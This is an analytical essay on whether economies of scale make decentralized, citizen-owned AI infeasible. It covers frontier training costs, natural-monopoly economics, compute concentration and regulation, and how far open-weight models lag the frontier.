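# Do economies of scale make decentralized, citizen-owned AI infeasible?

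## What is citizen-owned AI, and how could scale rule it out?

Citizen-owned AI is AI that ordinary people control, either individually or through cooperatives or accountable public bodies. They may control the trained model, the data that shapes it or the computers that run it. Today a few companies build and operate the most capable systems, and most users rent access on terms that those companies set and can change. Advocates of wider ownership expect AI to take over a growing share of paid work, and they worry that nearly everyone will depend on the owners of a few systems. The main objection to citizen ownership is that AI appears to have strong economies of scale, meaning that the cost of each unit falls as output grows, and such industries tend to favor a few very large producers.

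A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if its developer keeps the training data and code private. A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability available at a given time.

### The intelligence curse and the plan to diffuse AI

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) make one of the fullest arguments for spreading AI widely. The title adapts the resource curse, the tendency of many oil-rich and mineral-rich states to neglect their citizens because the state gets its money from natural resources rather than from taxing people's work. Drago and Laine argue that AI that can do most human jobs would put governments and companies everywhere in a similar position. Firms would stop hiring junior staff, then cut more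 senior staff, and the owners of capital could turn money into output with few workers. Once powerful actors no longer depend on people's labor, they lose their main incentive to invest in people, and people lose their bargaining power. This could happen without anyone intending it, but it is not certain. Norway found oil and remained a well-governed democracy, which Drago attributes to the strong civil service and low corruption it already had, in *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He doubts that the United States has institutions of that quality today.

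The remedy has three parts: Avert, Diffuse and Democratize. Avert means building defenses against catastrophes that AI could cause, such as engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. Diffuse means putting AI into the hands of ordinary people. Democratize means tying institutions more closely to the public, for instance through better ways of gathering citizens' views and campaign finance reform. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago and Laine said they worked backwards to this order. Democratize depends on Diffuse because democracy holds up best where people have economic power. Diffuse depends on Avert because a government that fears AI-made weapons has a strong reason to keep the technology from the public. If scale makes Diffuse impossible, voters will have to defend their position at the ballot box with little economic leverage.

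Diffuse has two stages. The first aims to lengthen the period in which people working with AI produce more than AI alone. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that a person steers, and they cite the coding assistant Cursor, which they call the fastest-growing AI start-up of early 2025, as a sign that such tools sell. They expected this period to last at least a few years. If the trend that the research group METR had measured continued, AI would need almost seven more years before it could complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability. AI has advanced quickly since then, and that estimate may well be too long.

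Later, AI does most of the work without human help. People delegate, own things and decide what is worth doing. Each person has an AI that shares their goals in fine detail and acts for them in the economy. The AI earns income for its owner, and the state taxes the owner on it, much as it taxes people on their income now.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, use an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek to explain why people might pay for the services of one person's AI even when a large company's model is smarter. Hayek held that markets outperform central planning because useful knowledge is scattered among individuals who can act on it where they are. Someone who keeps hearing the neighbors ask for a coffee shop knows something that a distant planner, however intelligent, does not. Text from the internet misses most knowledge of this kind. Drago and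 Laine accept that AI "will inherently be centralizing" and claim only that complete centralization is harder than it looks, since it would take surveillance on an enormous scale. But a company whose model works alongside millions of people can pick up a good deal of their local knowledge from the work itself, without added surveillance, so individuals keep their advantage only as long as they keep control of their data.

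That is one reason Drago and Laine want people to build a set of local tools. Easy fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset) would let a person or small business put their own judgment into a model. Control of local data would let them decide who learns from it. They could keep it off the public internet, use open models instead of a company's service, or sell the data without permanently giving up what made it valuable. Distributed training would let scattered groups train a model together, as the start-up Prime Intellect is trying to do. Local compute would give people their own hardware for running strong models, eventually with a graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work) in every home. Cheap models, especially open-weight ones, would stop the leading companies from charging what they like. Drago and Laine imagine a system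 that can do most of a skilled job for $20,000 a year. A company would gladly pay that to replace an employee, but few individuals could afford it.

Drago and Laine concede a good part of the cost problem. Capable GPUs are very expensive, and inference (running a trained model to produce answers) is cheap mainly for providers that pool requests from many users, which a household cannot do. As a stopgap, they suggest confidential computing, in which people rent data center machines with technical guarantees that the operator cannot see what runs there. This would keep the savings of scale, but people would not possess the hardware. Drago and Laine also say that augmenting human work is no permanent fix and could widen inequality by raising the returns to talent. They want it to provide enough time for many people to own part of the AI economy before human labor loses its value.

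### The objection from scale

The general objection starts from scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers add computing power and data. In *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes that if more resources produce more intelligence, AI systems grow bigger and gather in ever larger data centers, and the few parties that can afford them may capture all of the economic value. Barak worries that AI is heading this way by default. He shares much of Drago and Laine's outlook, though his post is not a reply to them. He holds that people, institutions and legislators can choose how much efficiency to trade for individual autonomy, and that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence.

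Drago and Laine hope that AI hardware will follow the path of the personal computer, from unaffordable to something everyone owns. In the 1960s computers were large, expensive machines from companies such as IBM. Hobbyists in California wanted small, cheap ones, and their movement led to the Apple II. Barak observes that AI has so far moved in the opposite direction. They could both be right, because a given level of capability can get cheaper every year until it runs on a desktop computer, while the most advanced models grow to need a data center. Whether the desktop model is then worth owning depends on what it has to compete with.

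Few published criticisms of Diffuse discuss scale. The most direct critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, prefers targeted rules to general diffusion in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). AI developers would be legally required to give third parties deep access to their models for fine-tuning and alignment. Competing providers could then adapt a company's model to different users without the security risks of publishing its weights. Training would stay as concentrated as it is now. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a related list of research projects, Greenblatt also doubts that AI which complements human workers would delay full automation by more than a little.

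The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel worries about employment instead. In *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, he favors models that belong to a particular user, but he sees no good reason why a company would keep an employee who has a local model if it could cheaply hand the job to an AI worker. His doubt about employment and Greenblatt's about delay would both apply even if GPUs were free.

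In the 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Drago answered one version of the scale objection, the claim that open-weight models can never catch up. Drago said that Chinese open-weight models were only about six months behind the frontier, although their developers had less access to the best chips, so "compute isn't everything". Drago allowed one exception, a hard takeoff, in which AI reaches superintelligence so fast that whoever gets there first has won.

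### Four activities and three meanings of "feasible"

Drago and Laine then tried part of the plan themselves by founding Workshop Labs to build personal models. It was a public benefit corporation, meaning it had a legal commitment to a social purpose. Drago promised privacy guarantees strong enough that customers would not have to trust the company with their data. In April 2026 the two joined Thinking Machines Lab, the company run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. A month earlier, Thinking Machines had announced a large chip deal with NVIDIA, which Axios covered in *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). According to NVIDIA, the deal covers at least one gigawatt of its next-generation systems, to be used for training frontier models and supplying customizable AI.

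We cannot tell from the order of events whether the price of compute drove Drago and Laine there, and the two companies' aims overlap. Thinking Machines' mission statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, cites *The Intelligence Curse* and argues that organizations gain most by owning an AI and tailoring it to their goals. It also calls for human judgment to shape models that "compete on the frontier", and such models are expensive to train.

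Discussions of "scale" often conflate four activities: training a frontier model, obtaining weights that somebody else trained, adapting those weights, and running them. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model, released in July 2026, which helps to distinguish these activities. Thinking Machines says Inkling is not the strongest model available, but it is large enough to show how the costs of the four activities differ.

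Engineers measure training compute, the arithmetic that goes into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inkling has 975 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and uses 41 billion of them for any one token (a short piece of text, image or sound). Its initial training ran over 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

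6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer pays for that once, however many people use the model afterwards, and pays for staff, data and failed experiments besides.

Users need only download the weights, but somebody must first have paid for the training and then decided to publish them. People who already have a copy can keep it, but they have no claim on the next version.

Adapting a model's weights takes far less data than training it did, and therefore far less computation. Thinking Machines rents out the infrastructure for this through a service called Tinker. In a toy demonstration, Inkling used Tinker to retrain itself never to use the letter "e", which prompting alone could not reliably achieve. Personal AI may require retraining too. *Guardian Angel*, by the writer Gwern, proposes one personalized model per user and argues that prompting a model with frozen weights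 will not produce it. Thinking Machines likewise holds that a prompt changes a model's surface behavior but not its deeper habits. If they are right, a citizen who wants a personal AI needs either the weights or the kind of access that Greenblatt wants the law to require.

Running Inkling takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or about 82 billion operations. By that estimate, its initial training used as much arithmetic as generating 135 trillion tokens, far more than any household will ever use. The difficulty of running it at home is fitting all 975 billion parameters in memory. At one byte each, they take up nearly a terabyte, many times what an ordinary computer has. Someone who buys a machine that large for private use will also leave it idle most of the day.

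So the objection could be sound for training and weak for adapting, and its force also depends on what "feasible" means. It could mean that citizens' AI is as good as the frontier, in which case citizens would have to train a frontier model themselves or find a developer willing to publish one immediately. More modestly, it could mean a short and stable lag between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Citizens could then rely on other people's training for as long as somebody kept publishing. It could also mean that citizens' AI is capable enough to keep them economically relevant, wherever the frontier is.

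Drago and Laine's argument depends only on economic relevance, which is also the hardest of these to measure. A model that does a plumber's accounts and writes quotes in the plumber's style might serve for years without an upgrade. One that trades shares, or negotiates against a richer party's model, could lose most of its value after falling a few months behind, because a small advantage in intelligence can decide such contests. Even matching the best models would not be enough if Raffel is right that companies have no use for the person who comes with the model.

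## Does frontier training have to be concentrated in a few firms or states?

### What a frontier model costs

The economies-of-scale objection looks strongest for training frontier models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, shows that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Costs have risen more slowly than compute because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49 percent more AI computing each year. A study by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

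As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 45 times as much as Inkling, and a separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that it cost $490 million. Data on closed models has been thin since early 2025, so another developer may well have spent more. If frontier training costs follow the trend from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a comparable frontier run in December 2026 would cost close to $3 billion.

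The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model, because a company first pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with just under 10 percent of that going to the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23 and 12 percent. A company that learns what worked for others might skip much of the experimentation, which would make the final run a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

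Salaries add to the cost of compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and development compute, $2.7 billion to inference, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else.

A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Developers don't have to pay this themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies instead, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But renting at this scale requires very long commitments. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that the company has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure, with some contracts lasting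 20 years. Epoch AI finds that institutional investors seem willing to lend against such commitments, at least when established suppliers take on part of the risk. A cooperative would need both the expected revenue and a supplier willing to take on some of the risk.

In the polemical paper *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) denies that these sums protect the leaders. OpenAI used less compute for pre-training (the initial training on huge amounts of text) with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5, because it got better results from further training of a smaller model. Grogan concludes that frontier capability no longer requires enormous pre-training budgets. That may be right about pre-training, but developers appear to spend the savings at other stages, and total spending has kept rising. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion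 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

### Fixed costs, natural monopoly and rising stakes

Let F be what a developer spends before it serves anyone, q the number of customers and c the cost of serving one more customer for a year. If the model lasts a year, the average cost per customer is

F/q + c.

Suppose the fixed cost F is $500 million, about the price of Grok 4's final run, and the added cost of each customer c is $50. A developer with one million customers has an average cost of $500 + $50 = $550 per customer, while one with 100 million has an average cost of $5 + $50 = $55. If the larger developer charges $55 and the smaller one matches that price, the smaller one loses $495 per customer, even though its model is just as good.

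A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(q) is the total cost of serving q customers, the condition for two firms is

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂).

In the example, C(q) = F + cq, so two firms together always spend exactly F more than one would, because they train two models where one would do. The condition therefore holds at any size, but the waste can be minor. Two firms with 100 million customers each spend $11 billion in total, while a monopolist serving the same people spends $10.5 billion. Having a choice may be worth more to customers than the extra $500 million.

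Several firms can survive in such a market because their models differ and their capacity is limited. A programmer and a novelist may prefer different models. The formula treats c as constant, but a leading firm that has run out of chips can't serve another customer at $50, so it can't absorb its rivals' customers, however low its average cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing by a factor of three to four a year, and demand by a factor of roughly ten.

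If F stayed the same, growing demand would gradually make room for more firms. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why this doesn't happen in some industries. Where customers reward quality and firms can raise it by spending more in advance, each firm chooses its own F. A bigger market makes every improvement worth more, so firms spend more on quality. Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost.

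A simple version of the model has N identical firms that compete by choosing how much to supply, and customers who spend S in total. Each firm earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost, and firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover F. With F fixed,

N = √(S/F),

so a market 100 times larger has room for ten times as many firms. Now let each firm choose a quality u at a sunk cost of F = u^β, which means that one percent more quality costs about β percent more. A firm improves its product until the next improvement costs as much as it earns. Together with free entry, that gives

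(N − 1)²/N = β/2.

The number of firms the market can support does not depend on S. If β is 8 (an arbitrary value), there is room for five firms whether customers spend $10 billion or $10 trillion, and growth in spending raises F rather than the number of firms.

Anthropic's accounts resemble this second case. On Epoch AI's figures, serving customers took about 40 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing 2026) puts the share at less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent in the first half of 2026. Revenue rose from about $4.5 billion in all of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The two shares come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable, but if F were fixed, the share spent on customers should have risen substantially.

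This is worse for a citizen-owned developer than natural monopoly itself. The market may have room for five firms, but the cost of entry rises as other firms succeed.

### What the economic models assume

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) finds that the leading developers compete fiercely, but that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later. Economies of scope arise because one general model can serve many uses more cheaply than a separate model for each. Korinek and Vipra worry mainly that the market could tip toward a firm that gets far enough ahead, and that a company that already controls chips, cloud services or popular software could use that position to favor its own model. They treat concentration as a tendency that policy can resist.

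Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, derive the conditions under which one firm takes over an AI market. A better model attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further, while old data loses its value. If firms learn from new data fast enough relative to that loss, equal competitors cannot stay equal and one of them takes the market, even without predatory pricing or barriers to entry. The result depends on two assumptions: customers care about a model's capability relative to its rivals', and doubling compute and data together more than doubles the economic capability they produce. The second is disputable, since technical measures of model performance show diminishing returns to scale. Zhang and Zhang reply that economic usefulness can grow faster than those measures. Their simulation confirms the results, but it is built on the same mechanisms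 as the theory, so it is not independent evidence about the real industry.

A model from Google DeepMind places the concentration elsewhere. In Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, any firm can run as many copies of an AI as it likes at the same price per copy. What limits a firm is coordination, because larger teams lose information in handoffs and drift toward private goals. In their worked example the best size for a firm is

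m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1,

where y measures how well its members coordinate. At y = 0.75, the value for ordinary workers in the example, the best size is six. At 0.95 it is 34, and as y approaches 1 it grows without limit. If copies of an AI coordinate that well and demand is deep enough, giant AI-heavy firms displace small ones. Imas and colleagues present this as a scenario, not a forecast, and cite evidence that teams of AI agents still coordinate badly. It is a problem for Drago and Laine all the same, since cheap and equal access to AI would not keep small producers in business.

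### The trillion-dollar cluster and the state

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that each generation of models would need a far larger cluster of chips, until around 2030 a single cluster would cost more than $1 trillion and draw about 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of US electricity production. Well before then, he expected AI to automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence, which would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that the public should not want private executives to command it. He therefore expected some form of US government project to be running the effort by 2027 or 2028, though he thought the companies might stay formally private and work with the state much as defense contractors do.

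Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2026 have held up well. He expected the largest training cluster to match about a million H100s (NVIDIA chips used as a standard unit of computing capacity), draw about a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. Aschenbrenner's forecast of about $500 billion in total AI investment for 2026 was too low. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected capital spending by the largest cloud companies alone at nearly $700 billion.

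The later steps toward a trillion-dollar cluster look harder. Aschenbrenner projected clusters of ten million H100s around 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, one of the largest planned sites, should have 3.7 million by January 2028. A few developers also can't outgrow everyone else indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the top two started with a 20 percent share and grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, quadrupling their compute every year would require global AI investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

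Aschenbrenner's date for a government project has not yet arrived, but the events of 2026 show that a state can control access to AI without financing it. Cloud companies, chip suppliers and private lenders are paying for the American build-out. Yet in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

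A few months earlier, the government had used its power as a customer. Grogan recounts that in February it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded the company from government contracts. Anthropic challenged these actions in court. Grogan concludes that a government should hold the weights of the models it relies on, so that no vendor can withdraw them. The same reasoning applies to citizens. In June, customers lost access to models that ran on someone else's servers, but an order to one company could not have erased copies people had already downloaded.

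### Three readings of concentrated compute

Some parts of the AI industry are much more concentrated than others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of firms' squared market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine firms of equal size, and cloud computing scores 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, scores 4,174. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only one company makes them.

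Competition authorities have mostly examined the links between cloud companies and model developers. In an April 2024 update to its work on foundation models, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA. It feared that firms with critical inputs could restrict access to them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) saw the contracts behind Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained rights to revenue, consultation and sensitive technical information, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all its suppliers, investors,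 customers and competitors, could put their own computing needs first.

The strongest counterargument is that these partnerships created competitors. Without money and chips from Amazon and Google, Anthropic might never have challenged OpenAI, and it now spreads its work across four kinds of chip and several clouds. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The CMA decided in 2024 and 2025 that the Amazon, Google and Microsoft partnerships did not qualify for a merger investigation. Its separate cloud services inquiry, which ended in July 2025, recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. The FTC named areas to watch in its report but imposed no remedies.

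Critics of corporate power think this approach is too narrow. *Computational Power and AI* (2023) describes a supply chain that one or a few firms monopolize at key points. Vipra and Sarah Myers West wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and West extend the argument to open models in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They grant that published weights let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but people still need chips, data, skilled labor and software tools, all of which large companies dominate. Meta and Google created the two leading software frameworks for building models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, so outsiders' work on them also benefits the companies. Akimitsu's upstream figures are good evidence for this view.

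But dependence on a supplier comes in degrees. Akimitsu argues that a chokepoint is dangerous mainly because a supplier can cut off an input, since a higher price for one part barely changes the cost of the finished product. After a cutoff, a household that already owns a computer and a set of weights can keep using both, but can't replace or expand them. This gives it real independence, though less as the hardware ages and better models appear elsewhere. So far, legislators have done more to support openness than to reduce concentration in the supply chain. The EU's AI Act, for example, spares developers of open models some paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk.

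Researchers in compute governance see concentration as useful. Girish Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can detect large clusters, count chips and deny them to particular buyers, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to track or withhold. The small number of suppliers makes enforcement practical. If advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon, a way to control access is worth having, and Drago and Laine's own plan puts safeguards against such catastrophes before diffusion.

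But compute is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given capability, a threshold that counts only the final training run misses most of a developer's research computing, and training spread across many sites could escape notice. Controls on compute could also keep citizens from powerful AI for reasons unrelated to safety. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that such controls risk centralizing power.

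Governments have adopted the idea unevenly. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that Inkling barely exceeds. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in a state law that year. All of these rules apply to developers of very large models. Sastry and colleagues likewise recommend excluding small-scale computing from any controls, which would exempt a computer in someone's home.

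## How closely can open models follow the frontier?

A cooperative that can't afford to train a frontier model can still use a model that someone else has trained and published. How much it gives up depends mostly on how far these open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score on a test and find how long ago a closed model first scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day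 every day until someone publishes a better open model, so release-day figures make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and gets four months. It uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on resampled data, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. That is a generous test. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag is six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by 8 index points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is worth about

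8/14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

The estimated gap depends at least as much on the choice of benchmark as on the statistics. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in mid-2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model toward a public test, or train on its questions by accident, and the makers of open models seem to do more of this. Part of the difference may also arise because some evaluators, to protect their questions, run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can be slightly worse than the originals. Still, the private tests are probably the better guide for anyone who wants a model for their own problems.

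Open models are also weaker in some fields than in others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because the institute has few simulations of that kind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) covers the newer GLM-5.3.

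Outside hacking, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the earlier Kimi K3 first on a website design test but 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time.

Open models still trail the frontier and are not steadily falling further behind, but it is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap there has narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, shows the lag falling from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5. But on the 17 benchmarks the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since, and Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four.

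All of these estimates compare models that the public can use, and the true gap is larger. *GLM-5.3*, a post in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally. The two companies often take months to release a model, and Chinese companies use that time to catch up. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it (an invented figure), Kimi's 64-day lag would have been about five months. The difference matters to anyone competing with Anthropic itself, though not to a small business competing with Anthropic's customers.

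### How followers manage with less compute

Epoch AI's data include a striking comparison. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published in January 2026, scores 148.2 on the Capabilities Index. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4. The uncertainty ranges, 145.1 to 154.6 and 144.4 to 154.3, overlap almost completely, so the two models are about equally capable as far as anyone can tell. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, which gives a ratio of

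(5 × 10²⁶) / (5.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 86.

Moonshot matched a closed model six and a half months later with little more than one percent of that model's estimated training compute, so a follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's spending.

The 86-fold gap in compute is not a reliable measure of how much more efficient training became in half a year, because Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative and Grok 4 looks inefficient even beside its contemporaries. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (also speculative), about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Kimi's advantage over GPT-5 is only about 11-fold, and Kimi scored slightly lower. The estimates also exclude compute used for failed experiments and for generating any outputs from other models that a developer may have trained on. And if Moonshot tuned Kimi more closely to public benchmarks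 than its competitors tuned their models, Kimi may compare less well in practice than on the index.

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had already shown where some of the savings come from. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 256 small specialist networks, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, so training takes about one eighteenth of the arithmetic it would take if all of them were. DeepSeek also did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory each number takes and lets the chips do roughly twice as many operations per second.

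The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.788 million hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

Many people mistook this sum for the full cost of building a rival to OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries. It covers only part of the cost of training R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra stage at $294,000. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it came out.

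Efficiency of this kind makes any given capability cheaper, but it also lets the richest developers go further. Suppose that a model's capability depends on A × C, where C is the compute that goes into it and A is how much a developer gets out of each unit. Reaching a fixed level T then takes

C = T/A,

so doubling A halves the bill. But DeepSeek published its methods, and its richer competitors can use them as well. If a leader has 50 times a follower's compute, its A × C is 50 times larger both before and after A doubles. Better methods can thus bring a useful model within reach of a modest budget without bringing its owner any closer to the frontier. The follower's bill has been rising as well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3.

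### Distillation and small models

Followers also save by learning from stronger models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek documented the process when it made smaller versions of R1. It collected questions, many of them with answers that a program could check, and generated several worked solutions to each. It discarded the wrong and unreadable ones, kept about 600,000, and added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other everyday tasks. Then it took existing open models from Alibaba and Meta, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. For each example, this kind of training minimizes

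−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, yₜ is the next token in the teacher's solution and p is the probability that the student gave it. A low probability means a large penalty, so the student comes to reproduce the teacher's working as well as its final answers.

The student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, solved only 47 percent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI lists the student at 62 percent, level with OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier.

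Models of that size matter for citizen ownership because they can run on a gaming computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models for a single top-end gaming GPU, which then cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, includes no later estimate for consumer hardware. Epoch AI's index suggests that the range still held in early 2026. In February, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba scored 144.9, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro eleven months earlier. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits within the 32 gigabytes of memory on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card. The uncertainty is wide, though. By September, Mozilla put the best model for one GPU 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis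 index, while the best open model of any size trailed by three.

Small models also tend to be narrower than their best scores suggest. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 61 percent on the science questions in Epoch AI's data, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in October 2024. On a broader test covering many subjects, it scored 52 percent, while Claude scored 77. A small model can learn a method of reasoning from its teacher, but it has less room for facts. That may be acceptable for a bookkeeping assistant that can look things up, but less so for a general adviser.

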